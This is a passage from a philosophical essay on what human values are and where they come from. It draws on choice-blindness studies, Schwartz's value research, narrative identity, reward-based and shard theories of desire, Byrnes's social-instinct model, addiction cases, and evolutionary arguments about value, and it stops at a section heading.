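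One explanation is that people notice the swap but don't like to mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports that people's pupils widened when the experimenter had switched their choice, whether or not they said anything. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable. If you think the experimenter is competent, it is natural to assume the mistake was yours.

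Politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* describes an online experiment in which people missed swaps that the instructions had told them to look for. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier studies had also found that people briefly come to like the option they wrongly think they chose. A participant who noticed the reversal but wanted to be polite could have given a vague answer, whereas many of Hall's participants gave good arguments.

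Still, trusting a questionnaire you have just filled in isn't foolish. If your bank statement shows that you bought a train ticket in March, you will probably believe it and might even think of a reason for the journey. The moral survey shows that people can easily find reasons for an opinion they think is theirs, but not that they had no opinion before.

### Chater's improvising mind

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and values to consult. When someone asks what you want, your mind improvises an answer that roughly fits what you have said and done before. On this view, people are consistent in the way a court is when it follows its earlier decisions, which doesn't require a principle behind them all.

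Ariely and colleagues had made a similar proposal about prices. They suggested that a person's first choice joins a "stock of decisional precedents". A shopper who agrees, for whatever reason, to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will then offer more than $25 for a rare one. Anyone who saw only her later decisions might think she had always known what wine was worth to her.

Suppose Mara turned down a short tour last winter because Tomas had a fever. Chater would expect this to make turning down the quartet easier, because she can now think of herself as someone who puts her son first. If she had gone on the tour and Tomas had recovered quickly with his grandmother, she might have found it just as natural to say yes to the quartet.

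This explains why people can be steady without a master plan. But precedents have to start somewhere, and Mara stayed at home that winter because she was frightened for Tomas, not because of a precedent. Chater could answer that her mind also improvised the fear, but then something made it improvise fear rather than indifference, and would do so again tomorrow. If her precedents reliably lead her to protect her son, she values him, and it doesn't much matter whether her brain stores that concern as a principle or as a set of past cases.

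Chater's view is more plausible when a person hasn't faced a similar question before, such as how many bedtimes a year of music is worth.

### Ideals across countries and years

Research on broad ideals, by contrast, suggests that people's values are related in an orderly way. Shalom Schwartz asked people in many countries how important each of ten values was as a guiding principle in their lives. His first large study, in 1992, covered 20 countries, and he and others have since added dozens more. Across countries, the ratings tend to form the same circle. People who rate achievement higher than others do also tend to rate power higher, so these two values are next to each other on the circle. The same people tend to give relatively low ratings to benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), so these values are on the opposite side. Values that favour novelty and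 independence are likewise opposite security, conformity and tradition.

The average order in which people rank values is also similar across countries. In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared representative samples from 13 countries, teachers from 56 and students from 54. Benevolence, universalism and self-direction were usually near the top, and power, tradition and stimulation near the bottom.

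Schwartz's circle shows which values conflict as well as which agree. Mara's dilemma would fit it well, since a place in an ambitious quartet is partly an achievement and caring for Tomas is clearly benevolence. Schwartz's findings suggest that values conflict in much the same way for most people, so the findings are not evidence against fragmentation in the sense of conflict.

The circle also comes from comparing people with one another, so it does not show whether any one person's values form a system. Bardi and colleagues therefore followed individuals over time in four studies. When someone came to care more about one value, its neighbours on the circle tended to rise a little and its opposites tended to fall. This would be surprising if people made up their answers afresh each time.

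Values also seem fairly stable over the years. Michele Vecchione and colleagues questioned young Italians at 20, 24 and 28, and those who cared more about tradition than their peers at 20 generally still did at 28. But this only measures people's positions relative to each other, which could stay the same even if everyone came to care much more about tradition. Researchers therefore also compare how each person ranks the ten values at different ages, and this order usually changes only moderately.

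### What a questionnaire can show

Schwartz's questionnaires record what people say about themselves. They can show which ideals people accept, which they put above others, and whether they give similar answers years later. They can't show what someone would give up for an ideal, because a person can rate benevolence as very important without giving anything up. They also can't show whether two people mean the same thing by the same word. When reading "loyal", one father may think of his family and another of his employer.

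People also use rating scales differently, and some rate everything as important. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all their answers. This is sensible, but the subtraction itself makes some values look opposed, because nobody can rate everything above their own average. The correction can't explain why particular values, such as power and universalism, are opposed in one country after another.

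Stable answers could partly reflect a stable self-image. A man who has called himself generous since he was a student may keep ticking the same box long after he has stopped giving anything away. Family and colleagues could help check this, as could records of how people spent their time and money.

### Prices, snap choices and ideals

The two bodies of research may be about different things. Most experiments on constructed preferences concern a bet, a bottle of wine or a stranger's face. People have no lasting commitment to something like a keyboard, so they unsurprisingly have to work out its price on the spot. Schwartz asks about ideals that people have had years to think about.

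The moral survey suggests that this answer is too simple, because Hall and colleagues used general principles as well as current issues, and people were no better at noticing when the principles had been reversed. But one of the principles was that it is more important for a society to protect its citizens' personal integrity than to promote their welfare. Someone can care deeply about both for a lifetime without deciding which matters more, so they may be deciding for the first time when they answer the survey.

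If this is right, people may have lasting concerns but few lasting views on how much of one they would give up for another. Ariely's students could rank two wines but had no firm price for either. Mara's friends could confidently predict that in ten years she will still care about music and her son, but not how many rehearsals she would miss for his school play.

Researchers could test this by using both methods on the same people. They could measure how stable each person's ideals are over several years, then offer real choices in which two of those ideals conflict, varying only the wording. If the wording changed everyone's choices equally, the stability of a person's ideals would be of little use in predicting how they will act. If it had less effect on people with stable ideals, that would suggest their ideals influence what they choose.

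*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* makes the stronger claim that people may not reliably know whether even a familiar activity is pleasant. That may be true of someone listening to an unusual piece of music once, but it is hard to believe of Mara, who has played the violin through injuries, bereavement and several changes of job.

### Unity through a story

Some philosophers accept that people start out with a jumble of concerns, but argue that a person can make them into a whole. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that we understand what people do by placing it in a story. A man digging in his garden might be taking exercise, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife, and we need to know something of his life to say which. MacIntyre thought a whole life could have the unity of a quest, in which people learn what they are looking for as they go along.

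In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman argued that people become persons, in the full sense, by understanding their lives as an unfolding story. They needn't tell the story to anyone, but they must be able to explain parts of it when asked. The story must also fit the basic facts, which rules out that of a man who explains his life by his years as Napoleon's general.

Mara can tell at least two coherent stories about her life. In one, her father gave up his evenings to listen to her practise, and now it is her turn to give up hers for Tomas. In the other, her father gave her music, and Tomas should grow up with a mother who still lives by it. The first story makes sense of refusing the quartet, and the second makes sense of joining it. Both fit the facts, so she can't decide what to do just by looking for a coherent story. MacIntyre would say she can also draw on what her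 community has learned about being a good parent and a good musician. That would help her, but the help would come from those standards rather than from having a story.

Choice blindness is another reason for caution, because people who can defend an opinion they never held can surely tell a convincing story about values they don't have. Mara should therefore ask whether her story would have surprised her a year ago, before she had anything to justify.

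In his essay "Against Narrativity" (2004), Galen Strawson denied both that everyone experiences life as a story and that everyone should. He called himself "Episodic", meaning that he has little sense that the self he is now was there in the distant past or will be there in the future. He knows that he is the same human being who went to his school, but he doesn't experience that past as part of a story.

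Suppose Mara is like this. She would think about Tomas's face when she leaves and how the slow movement sounds with four players, and would decide without asking how her choice fit into a story of her life. She might decide just as well, and be just as reliable a mother, as someone who sees their life as a story. If we accept Strawson's description of himself, his case refutes the claim that everyone lives a narrative. It doesn't show that stories never help, and a person who has to keep a promise for twenty years may well find one useful.

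### Turning habits into goals

Shard theory suggests another way that fragments could form a whole. One writer sympathetic to the theory notes that people can change their behaviour very quickly. A man who has eaten pork all his life hears a convincing argument that pigs can suffer, and stops. Someone trapped in a police state can display exactly the values the authorities want to see. Any shard that formed in response to the argument or the police would be far too new to outweigh habits from childhood. The writer concludes that people also have a planner, which forms a picture of their shards and looks for plans that satisfy them as a whole.

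The planner can't simply add up the shards, because many are not goals. Some are reactions to one kind of situation, which the planner first has to turn into something that could apply elsewhere. The writer compares this to compiling, which translates a program into instructions a computer can carry out. A woman who panics at the sight of spiders may decide that the panic is a nuisance and try to get rid of it, or she may decide that she dislikes spiders and wants to live where there are none. A man who grew up obeying certain rules may conclude that the rules matter in themselves, or that they were only ever a way of making people happy.

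Sudden changes may not be evidence of a planner. Like the teenager who gave up eggs, the man may already have cared about animals, so a new belief could have been enough to change what he ate. The writer acknowledges that a deep trauma or love for a child can override the planner's decisions, so the planner unifies a person's values only part of the time. To satisfy the shards as a whole, the planner would also need to know how much weight each one has. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students gave different weights to the same odds depending on whether they were choosing or pricing, which suggests there may be no fixed weights to discover.

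The idea of translation is more useful, and doesn't depend on a separate planner. Mara has put Tomas to bed every night for five years, perhaps because she wants him to feel safe. In that case his grandmother can read to him on rehearsal nights, and much of the conflict disappears. But Mara may want to be there herself, and then no substitute will do. The same question applies to the quartet. She may want to play with other people, which she could do with friends on Sunday afternoons, or she may want to play at the highest level she can reach, which she couldn't do that way.

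Her past may not show which translation is right, because being there and making him feel safe have always gone together. She could join the quartet for three months and see what she misses. That would be better evidence than another evening of reflection. But if Chater is right, the three months will also become a precedent, and may change what she wants as well as reveal it.

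## What a naturalistic theory of human values has to explain

If Mara joins the quartet for three months to find out what she values, she assumes there is a fact about her to find. A naturalistic theory of values should explain what sort of fact this is. A theory is naturalistic if it explains why people care about things by causes that scientists recognise, such as natural selection, learning and brain activity. Such a theory can accept that some things really have worth. But if it explains Mara's love of music by the goodness of music, it also has to explain how that goodness could affect her brain.

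A naturalistic theory of human values has to explain at least four things: which state of a person is a value, how an inborn reaction to something as simple as a smile can grow into concern for a friend's welfare, how people can value things that have never rewarded them, and how they can decide that one of their values is a mistake and try to acquire another.

### Which state of a person is a value?

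Mara values playing even while she is asleep, so the value can't just be a feeling she has at the time. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), look for it in the brain's reward system. On their view, as described in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024), this system keeps estimating how much reward is about to arrive. Its learning signal is the reward that does arrive minus that estimate, like r − V in the rule for Mara's juice.

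On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, to want something for its own sake is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward. In their example, Juan is learning to dance, and his partner smiles when he steps back at the right moment. If the smile triggers his reward system's learning signal, Juan wanted the smile, probably because he wants his partner's approval. He still wants approval when he is asleep, because his brain is still organised so that approval would trigger the signal, just as a lamp is still connected to its switch when it is off.

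Pope and Turner would instead say that Juan's values are the tendencies that the signal has trained in him through past smiles. Pober also thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the system. In Pober's example, Marge finds the thought of frogs' legs disgusting, but she tries them to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. If wanting something means that the brain treats it as a reward when it arrives, Marge seems to have wanted frogs' legs even when the thought of them disgusted her. Pober therefore identifies desire with the *expectation* of reward, which Marge acquired only after tasting them.

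Carruthers gives feeling a larger role. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he describes a desire as a representation of an action or outcome that has pleasure built into it. When Mara imagines a rehearsal, her brain responds with some pleasure, which becomes part of how she represents the rehearsal. The pleasure can be too slight to notice, or even unconscious.

The AI researcher John Wentworth, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), says that a person's values are roughly whatever they yearn for when they imagine it. He contrasts values with "Goodness", the messages that parents, teachers and books pass on about what people should value. Some of these messages, such as the rule against stealing, help everyone get more of what they want. Others seem designed to make children easier to manage. Wentworth doesn't recommend ignoring all of them, and imagines a man who does and ends up broke or shut out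 by people who no longer trust him.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay objects that a value doesn't require yearning. The commenter firmly believes in helping sick friends, but finds the thought of doing a sick friend's shopping merely annoying. Wentworth could ask how the commenter feels when imagining the friend alone with an empty fridge. That might bring out a feeling, but the commenter would presumably do the shopping even without it.

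### A man who craves heroin and wants to stop

Suppose Daniel has used heroin for six years. It gives him little pleasure now, but he craves it more than anything else. He wishes he could stop, because he is losing his daughter's trust. Most of us would say that Daniel values his daughter and doesn't value heroin. A theory of values should either explain why this is right or give us a good reason to stop saying it.

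The case is awkward for Arpaly and Schroeder. According to the review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the desire for a food normally settles at a level that matches the satisfaction the food brings. Addictive drugs stimulate the reward system artificially, so the desire for them can keep growing. Heroin would then be what Daniel wants most, and if he neglects his daughter for it, he should be as bad as someone who neglects a child for any other strong desire. But we don't usually think so. Arpaly and Schroeder describe a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine. We blame this parent, but probably less than one who did it to watch a football match.

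They reply that Daniel's desire is weaker than it looks. Some of his behaviour is habit, and his brain expects far more reward from heroin than it receives, which produces cravings out of proportion to the desire. The reviewer finds neither answer convincing. People can often overcome a tic once they notice it, but noticing an addiction doesn't weaken it. And a craving may be how a strong desire feels when unsatisfied. Pober adds that the argument about expectation depends on identifying desire with the reward received. If desire is the expectation, as he thinks, Daniel's inflated expectation is a strong desire for heroin.

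On Pope and Turner's theory, Daniel has a heroin shard and another shard that grew from life with his daughter. This describes his conflict well, but if the stronger tendency is the more important value, then heroin is his more important value. The philosopher Warren Quinn gave a reason to doubt that having a tendency is enough for valuing something. He imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, although he gets no pleasure from it and can't say what is good about it. It would be strange to say that the man even *wants* the radios on, let alone that he values having them on. *Reconciling and Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction* (Philosophy News) describes addiction in a similar way, as a lasting disposition to be directly motivated to take a drug by the sight of something connected with it. It questions whether philosophers should go on calling this a desire.

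Carruthers has the opposite difficulty, because research suggests that people can want drugs badly without getting or expecting any pleasure from them. But he also thinks that desires include an urge, separate from the pleasure, that leads to action unless the person holds it back. Daniel's craving could be mostly urge. His resolution to stop would then be an intention, which Carruthers, in *The Will*, calls "cold" because it contains no feeling. Intentions can withstand some temptation, partly because people who have made up their minds stop considering the alternatives. This fits the view in *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) that people can't control what their dopamine system does but may still control how it affects their actions. Daniel can't help craving heroin when he passes his dealer's house, but he can walk home another way.

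Another commenter used addiction to attack Wentworth's distinction. Daniel and a gay man in a society that condemns gay relationships both yearn for something that people around them call bad, and both may hate themselves for it. In Wentworth's terms, both have a conflict between their values and Goodness, yet the cases seem quite different. The commenter argues that Daniel is right about what he wants to want, while the gay man is wrong about it because he has mistaken society's verdict for his own.

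Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth says that drugs like heroin can overwrite a person's values. People have good reason to avoid this beforehand, but afterwards they have no particular reason, from their own point of view, to undo it. That may be true of someone who is content to be addicted, but Daniel's daughter gives him an excellent reason to undo it.

The commenter doesn't say how to tell what someone really wants to want, but we could test it by imagining that other people stopped disapproving. Daniel would probably still wish to stop using heroin even if everyone around him approved of it, because he would still be losing his daughter's trust. The other man would probably no longer wish to change if everyone approved of gay relationships. That wish wouldn't always disappear, since a man might hold a religious rule against gay relationships for its own sake and keep it even if nobody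 else did. He would then have two conflicting values, although he might still be mistaken about one of them.

A lasting value may be a combination of brain states that usually occur together, including a readiness to act, feelings about the object and a judgement that it matters. Griffiths argued that "emotion" covers at least two kinds of state, much as "jade" covers two different minerals, and in *Explaining our Actions* (2025) Carruthers says something similar about the ordinary notion of desire. In Daniel, the states that make up a value no longer occur together. Much of his behaviour is now directed at getting heroin, while his love, his approval and his plans for the future are still directed at his daughter. This answer is less tidy than those the other theories give, but it explains why we hesitate over Daniel and not over Mara.

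### From an inborn signal to a friend's welfare

Whichever state a value is, a theory has to explain how that state comes to be about something as complicated as a friend's welfare. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, sets out an explanation in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. He first proposed it in 2022 and has revised it several times since.

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, has almost no knowledge at birth and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, consists largely of genetically specified circuits. It controls inborn reactions such as hunger and fear, and sends the learning system the signals that train it. It also does some simple sensory processing of its own, so it can detect something like a face before the learning system has learned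 to recognize faces.

In this model, a set of circuits that Byrnes calls "Thought Assessors" connects the two systems. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering system from whatever the person is thinking. Suppose a small girl meets her uncle for the first time. Her steering system detects an unfamiliar adult close by and makes her afraid, and an assessor learns to predict fear when she sees him. But he stays and plays with her, and nothing bad happens. Her steering system calms her down, and the assessor learns to predict calm instead. On his next visit the steering system relies on this prediction, so she isn't afraid of him, even though her genes contain nothing about him.

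Turner argued that genes can't connect a reaction to a concept when they can't predict where in the brain the concept will be. One possible answer is that an assessor can start with connections from many parts of the learning system and keep those that help it predict. Genes then only need to specify where the assessor's output goes.

To explain concern for other people, Byrnes adds that thinking about someone else's pain uses some of the same brain activity as thinking about your own. Suppose Mara sees Irene catch her fingers in a door. The explanation would go like this:

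1. Mara has hurt her own hands before, so an assessor has learned to predict a wince when she thinks of her fingers being crushed.
2. The thought of Irene's fingers in the door partly overlaps with that thought.
3. The assessor therefore sends the steering system a weaker version of the same signal.
4. An inborn circuit combines this signal with evidence that Mara is attending to another person, and with how much she likes that person.
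5. Because she likes Irene, the circuit makes Irene's pain unpleasant for Mara and Irene's relief rewarding.
6. These rewards train Mara to help Irene, and eventually to respond to less visible troubles, such as a lost job.

Byrnes calls the signal in the third step a "transient empathetic simulation". It is quick and involuntary, whereas in ordinary empathy the signal lasts long enough for Mara's feelings to match Irene's. The transient signal doesn't always lead to kindness. If Irene were a hated rival, the circuit might make Mara enjoy Irene's pain.

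The third step has a problem. Mara's fingers don't hurt when Irene's do, so the assessor has made a false prediction and should learn not to repeat it. After seeing enough injuries to other people, Mara should stop feeling anything when she sees one. Byrnes suggests that the steering system detects when she is attending to someone else and doesn't correct the assessor in those cases. He thinks another assessor, trained by simple signs that a person is present, might make this possible.

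In the first version, Byrnes's main example of a social instinct was envy. By July 2024 he doubted that envy was a social instinct. A child who wants juice may be just as frustrated by an empty shop shelf as by another child's juice box, but we call the feeling envy only when somebody else has the juice. Byrnes's new main example was a drive to feel liked and admired, especially by people one admires. He has since distinguished a social reward that makes us care about other people's pleasure and suffering from one that makes us care about their approval. He thinks approval leads to pride as well as a desire for status, which is why people sometimes defend a principle that everyone around them scorns.

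Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes says his accounts of imprinting and the fear of strangers are mainly exercises in how such circuits could work. One of his arguments for transient empathetic simulation is that he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. That argument is persuasive only if the rest of his model is right. A sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls the model "far from validated in its details".

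The essay describes some supporting evidence. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead mice to seek company. These results support the idea of an inborn steering system, but they don't show that it learns about concepts through assessors.

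Songbirds are a better test of that idea. A young bird remembers an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the remembered song, and these error signals are suppressed when it sings to a mate. So a reward signal can depend on what the animal has learned and on the company it is in. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman used a computer model to show how simple cues can lead to more complicated concepts. The model began with an inborn ability to notice when one thing makes another move. It used this to learn what hands look like, then used hands to work out where people were looking. Nobody has yet shown how such a process leads to concern for a friend.

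### Caring about people who don't exist yet

Suppose Helen is seventy, has no children, and leaves her savings to build a sea wall that her town won't need for a hundred years. None of the people it will protect has ever smiled at her, and she will never learn whether it works. She can't have a particular person in mind, since nobody knows who will be living there.

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory can explain what it would be for Helen to value these people's safety. On their theory, a person can want something that has never happened, as long as her brain is organised so that the thought of it happening would contribute to a reward signal. It is harder to explain how Helen's brain came to be organised this way.

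Part of the answer is that concepts are general. As a child, Helen learned to care when people near her lost something they loved, and she also learned what a home is and what a flood does. Nothing in these concepts limits them to people who are alive now. If the thought of Irene's fingers can affect Mara because it overlaps with a thought about Mara's own, the thought of a family flooded out of its home a century from now can affect Helen because it overlaps with thoughts about families she has known. The overlap is smaller, so her reaction should be weaker. Helen also has no face or voice to signal to her steering system that she is attending to a person, so Byrnes's model would have to allow imagination to provide that signal.

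New information can also extend an old value without any new reward, as may have happened when the teenager read about hens and gave up eggs. Helen, too, may have read that the sea is rising and realised that this threatened something she already cared about.

But most people know that others will live after them, and few leave their savings to strangers. Helen may have grown up among people who admired those who plant trees for the next generation. If Byrnes is right about approval, imagining what such people would think of her could make the plan attractive, even if they are all dead. It wouldn't follow that she wants the wall to win their approval, any more than Mara now plays to win her father's.

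To try to separate these explanations, researchers could ask some people to imagine a day in the life of a child in their town a century from now, teach others that decent people provide for the future, and later ask both groups to donate to a project like the sea wall. If only imagining the child's day increased donations, that would favour the overlapping-thoughts explanation. If the teaching had the larger and more lasting effect, concern for future people would look more like an internalised norm.

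### Deciding that you valued the wrong thing

When people change what they value, they sometimes say that they were wrong before. A lawyer may say she spent ten years chasing a partnership she never really wanted, and a man may be embarrassed by the cause he thought was everything at nineteen. If values are only tendencies built by reward, it is easy to explain why the lawyer changed but harder to explain why she calls the change a correction.

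In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) take such remarks as evidence that people have beliefs about their own values, which can be false. They propose that reward is the evidence for these beliefs. One of them describes enjoying escamoles and then feeling disgusted on hearing that they are ant larvae. On reflection he discounts some of the disgust, because he would feel it about any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were. Daniel could likewise reason that his craving for heroin is weak evidence of what he cares about, because heroin produces cravings in people who care about all sorts of things.

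The proposal explains how people talk well, but it doesn't make clear what these beliefs are about. Wentworth and Lorell say only that a person's values are some high-level structure in the mind, rather than what the person says, chooses or enjoys at the moment.

In *On Valence*, Carruthers argues against the theory that pleasure is just a command, such as "more of this!", which couldn't be true or false. He thinks pleasure represents how useful something is for survival and reproduction, so it can be mistaken. But people don't usually worry about this kind of mistake. Mara's love for her adopted brother might misrepresent his value to her genes, but she wouldn't think she had to correct it.

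The American philosopher John Dewey looked for mistakes in people's values by examining what happens when they act on them. *Theory of Valuation* (1939) discusses Charles Lamb's comic tale of people who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down a house whenever they want more. Dewey argued that we can't judge a goal properly without considering what it takes to reach it. People who noticed that each dinner destroyed a house would instead want pork they could cook without losing one. The lawyer may have gone through a similar process. She wanted the partnership when she pictured the title, but stopped wanting it when she saw how the work affected her evenings.

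Peter Railton developed a related idea in his 1986 essay "Moral Realism". His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse, though a doctor could discover both facts. Railton says that what is good for Lonnie is what he would want himself to want if he knew all about his own condition and circumstances, which in this case is clear liquids. This explains how Lonnie can be wrong about what is good for him. It also explains how he can learn, because if he happens to drink something clear, he will feel better and may want it the next time.

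Railton's account works well for Daniel, who would hardly want to crave heroin if he knew more. Whether it works for Mara is less clear. To know whether to join the quartet, a fully informed Mara would have to know what it would be like to live with the quartet and without it, and many philosophers doubt that one person could hold both lives in mind and compare them fairly. Life with the quartet might also change what she thinks a good life is.

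In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard asks how someone can work to acquire a value she doesn't yet have. She describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. The music mostly sends her to sleep, so she promises herself chocolate to get through it. She wouldn't need the class if she already valued the music, but it is hard to see why she would go to so much trouble if she doesn't. Callard answers that the student acts on a reason she only partly grasps. She has some sense that the music is worth loving, knows that this sense is poor, and expects to understand the music's value better later. The chocolate helps her stay awake, but she would be disappointed if it were all she gained from the class.

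A naturalist can explain a good deal of this. The student has seen what music does for people she admires, and believes them when they say it is worth the effort. She has enjoyed a few minutes of it herself. She can arrange her own rewards and repeat the experience until her brain begins to respond to things she couldn't hear at first. A naturalist will find it harder to explain why we should say that she has *learned* something and not just trained herself to like it. Someone could also take heroin until he loved it, and we wouldn't say that he had come to appreciate it.

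Dewey and Railton suggest a partial answer. The student's new love is likely to survive more experience, fit with other things she cares about, and seem worth what she gave up for it when she looks back. A love of heroin usually fails all three tests. But someone could train himself into a narrow, cheerful love of money that passed them all, and he would still have to ask whether money was worth loving.

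### What evolution, reward and culture can each explain

Evolutionary and reward-history accounts each supply part of these answers. On a cultural account, people take many of their values from those around them. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Byrnes gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who loves a style of dress because older girls wear it, and would be insulted to hear that she was only copying them. She rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue. She also has a favourite way of arranging her pillows that she learned from nobody. Wentworth agrees that the style is one of her own values if it attracts her in itself, and not only because she wants people to like her. A cultural account can explain where she got the style, but not, without some addition, why she adopted it and rejected her parents' message about kindness. It also explains little about how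 she arranges her pillows.

| | Evolutionary account | Reward-history account | Cultural account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Says which state is the value** | No. It explains why capacities spread, and several states could be the value. | Partly. It identifies trained tendencies, but gives no clear reason to exclude Daniel's craving. | Partly. It separates rules people hold for their own sake from rules they only obey, but leaves out private likings. |
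| **Explains how a simple signal comes to concern a friend's welfare** | Partly. It explains why people react to certain cues, but not how the cues connect to learned concepts. | Partly. It explains what reward trains, but needs something like Byrnes's model to explain why a friend's relief is rewarding. | No. It assumes children who already care about other people. |
| **Explains concern for people not yet born** | Partly. Such concern could be a by-product of sympathy for people nearby. | Partly. General concepts and planning can extend old concerns to new cases. | Mostly. People can teach it as a norm, though this leaves open how the teaching changes feelings. |
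| **Explains how people correct their values and acquire new ones** | No. It can explain the ability to learn, but not what counts as a correction. | Partly. It explains how experience changes values, but not why some changes are improvements. | Partly. It supplies teachers and standards, but not a way to tell when the standards are wrong. |

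## Whether a value's origin counts for or against its worth

Knowing exactly how Mara came to love her son Tomas would not tell us whether he deserves that love. Some philosophers think evolution can still help answer such questions, because it made certain things good for us. Others think that once we see how evolution shaped our values, we can no longer believe that they respond to worth that exists independently of them.

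### Getting worth out of evolution

In his 2009 dissertation, *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, Felis starts from Aristotle's idea that what is good for a living thing depends on its *telos*, the end that its parts and activities serve. Natural selection has organised living things for reproduction, so Felis concludes that each organism's own reproduction has intrinsic value to it. By "intrinsic" he means good for that organism as an end, not good because of internal properties alone. Food, shelter and a mate are good for it as means to that end. He thinks this applies to people too, whether or not they realise it. A woman who decides not to have children may be acting against her biological interest, though Felis denies that she does anything wrong.

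Felis admits that this provides only a standard of prudence. A bacterium or a baboon can do well or badly by it, but it gives nobody a reason to care how anyone else is doing. To reach morality, he looks for interests that people share. A rich, childless uncle who supports his nephew's family helps to pass on genes they share. Such shared interests extend only to the family or group, but a useful idea can help people who aren't related to its inventor. Felis concludes that taking part in culture is valuable to every human being, and that nobody should shut others out of it, as racist and sexist customs do.

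The first step is doubtful. A male redback spider often somersaults onto the female's fangs while they mate, and a male that she eats tends to father more offspring. Being eaten therefore meets Felis's standard, but we can accept that it helps him reproduce and still doubt that it is good for him. The step to morality is just as doubtful. Even if culture helps everyone to reproduce, a tyrant could enjoy other people's inventions while keeping a minority out of school. Culture has also given people contraception, which is hard to count as a benefit if culture is valuable because it helps people reproduce.

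Experience is central to Elżanowski's account in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2024). He thinks values first appeared when molecules began to copy themselves, about 3.5 billion years ago. Some conditions helped the copying and others hindered it, although nothing yet felt the difference. Much later, vertebrate brains "translated" these benefits and harms into good and bad experiences. Injury was felt as pain, a predator's attack as fear, and lack of food as hunger. Animals that had these experiences could choose how to respond, while simpler ones had only reflexes. But pleasure is an end in itself for whoever feels it, so some animals began to seek it even when it didn't help them reproduce, as adult mammals and birds do when they play.

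In Elżanowski's view, all genuine human values depend on such experiences. Justice and freedom matter because they affect who gets to live well, and a norm that improves nobody's experience has no value, however sincerely people have internalised it. On his theory, suffering can be more extreme than pleasure because an injury can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, whereas no meal or mate can guarantee its reproductive success. Pain therefore grows with the danger, while pleasure soon fades.

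Elżanowski admits that this account has a gap. He quotes the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who asked in 1944 how a sequence of neutral facts could "give value as a final product". Elżanowski can explain why animals that felt pain did better than those that didn't, but not how activity in a brain comes to feel bad. Even if scientists explained why Mara's pain feels bad to her, they would still not have shown that Irene has a reason to relieve it.

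### Hume's gap and Moore's open question

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what *is* the case and then, without explanation, start to say what people *ought* to do. Here is a short example:

1. Ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants.
2. So parents ought to care for their children.

The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow. An argument of the same form would show that male lions ought to kill cubs fathered by other males. The conclusion would follow if we added the premise that everyone ought to do whatever left their ancestors more descendants, but that premise is itself a claim about what people ought to do. No biologist could establish it by studying descendants, and hardly anyone would accept it.

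Felis argues that if every value claim needs another to support it, the support must go on forever, run in a circle, or stop at a claim justified in some other way. He therefore looks for a claim that is both a fact and a value, and thinks "reproduction is this organism's end" is one. But that sentence can mean either that selection has built bodies that tend to reproduce or that reproduction is worth something to the organism. Biological evidence supports only the first meaning.

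Elżanowski faces the same gap when he moves from the fact that animals try to escape pain to the claim that pain is bad. He needs the premise that suffering is bad for whoever suffers. Almost everybody accepts that premise, which makes his theory more plausible than Felis's, but it is an ethical premise, and his account of how pain evolved does nothing to prove it.

Moore's "open question" argument raises a related difficulty. If someone defines "good" as "helpful to reproduction", we can still ask whether what helps reproduction is good. If the two expressions meant the same thing, this would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried, but someone might ask it seriously. The same is true if we define "good" as "pleasant", since we can still ask whether a bully's pleasure in tormenting someone is good.

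Moore's test shows less than he hoped, because an open question is evidence only that two expressions differ in meaning, not that they refer to different things. People could once wonder whether water was H₂O, for example, although it is. Felis points out that Moore later called his own supposed proofs that "good" is indefinable "certainly fallacious". Felis holds that humanity's highest good is to create and pass on culture, and says that if someone doubts this, the doubt is at most a reason to look again at his arguments.

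That is fair, but he still has a lot to show. Chemists could show that water is H₂O because this explains how water behaves. Adding "and reproduction is good" to everything biologists know about redback spiders doesn't help us understand the spiders any better.

A recent version of the open question applies even to facts about what we ought to do. In his book *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson holds that people know many truths of this kind, and that these truths don't depend on anybody's mind. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) answers that even if this is so, knowing such a fact doesn't settle what *to do*. Mara might learn that she ought to join the quartet and still have to decide whether to join. If Clarke-Doane is right, the open question arises for facts of every sort, so it gives us no special reason to distrust evolutionary ones.

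### Street's Darwinian dilemma

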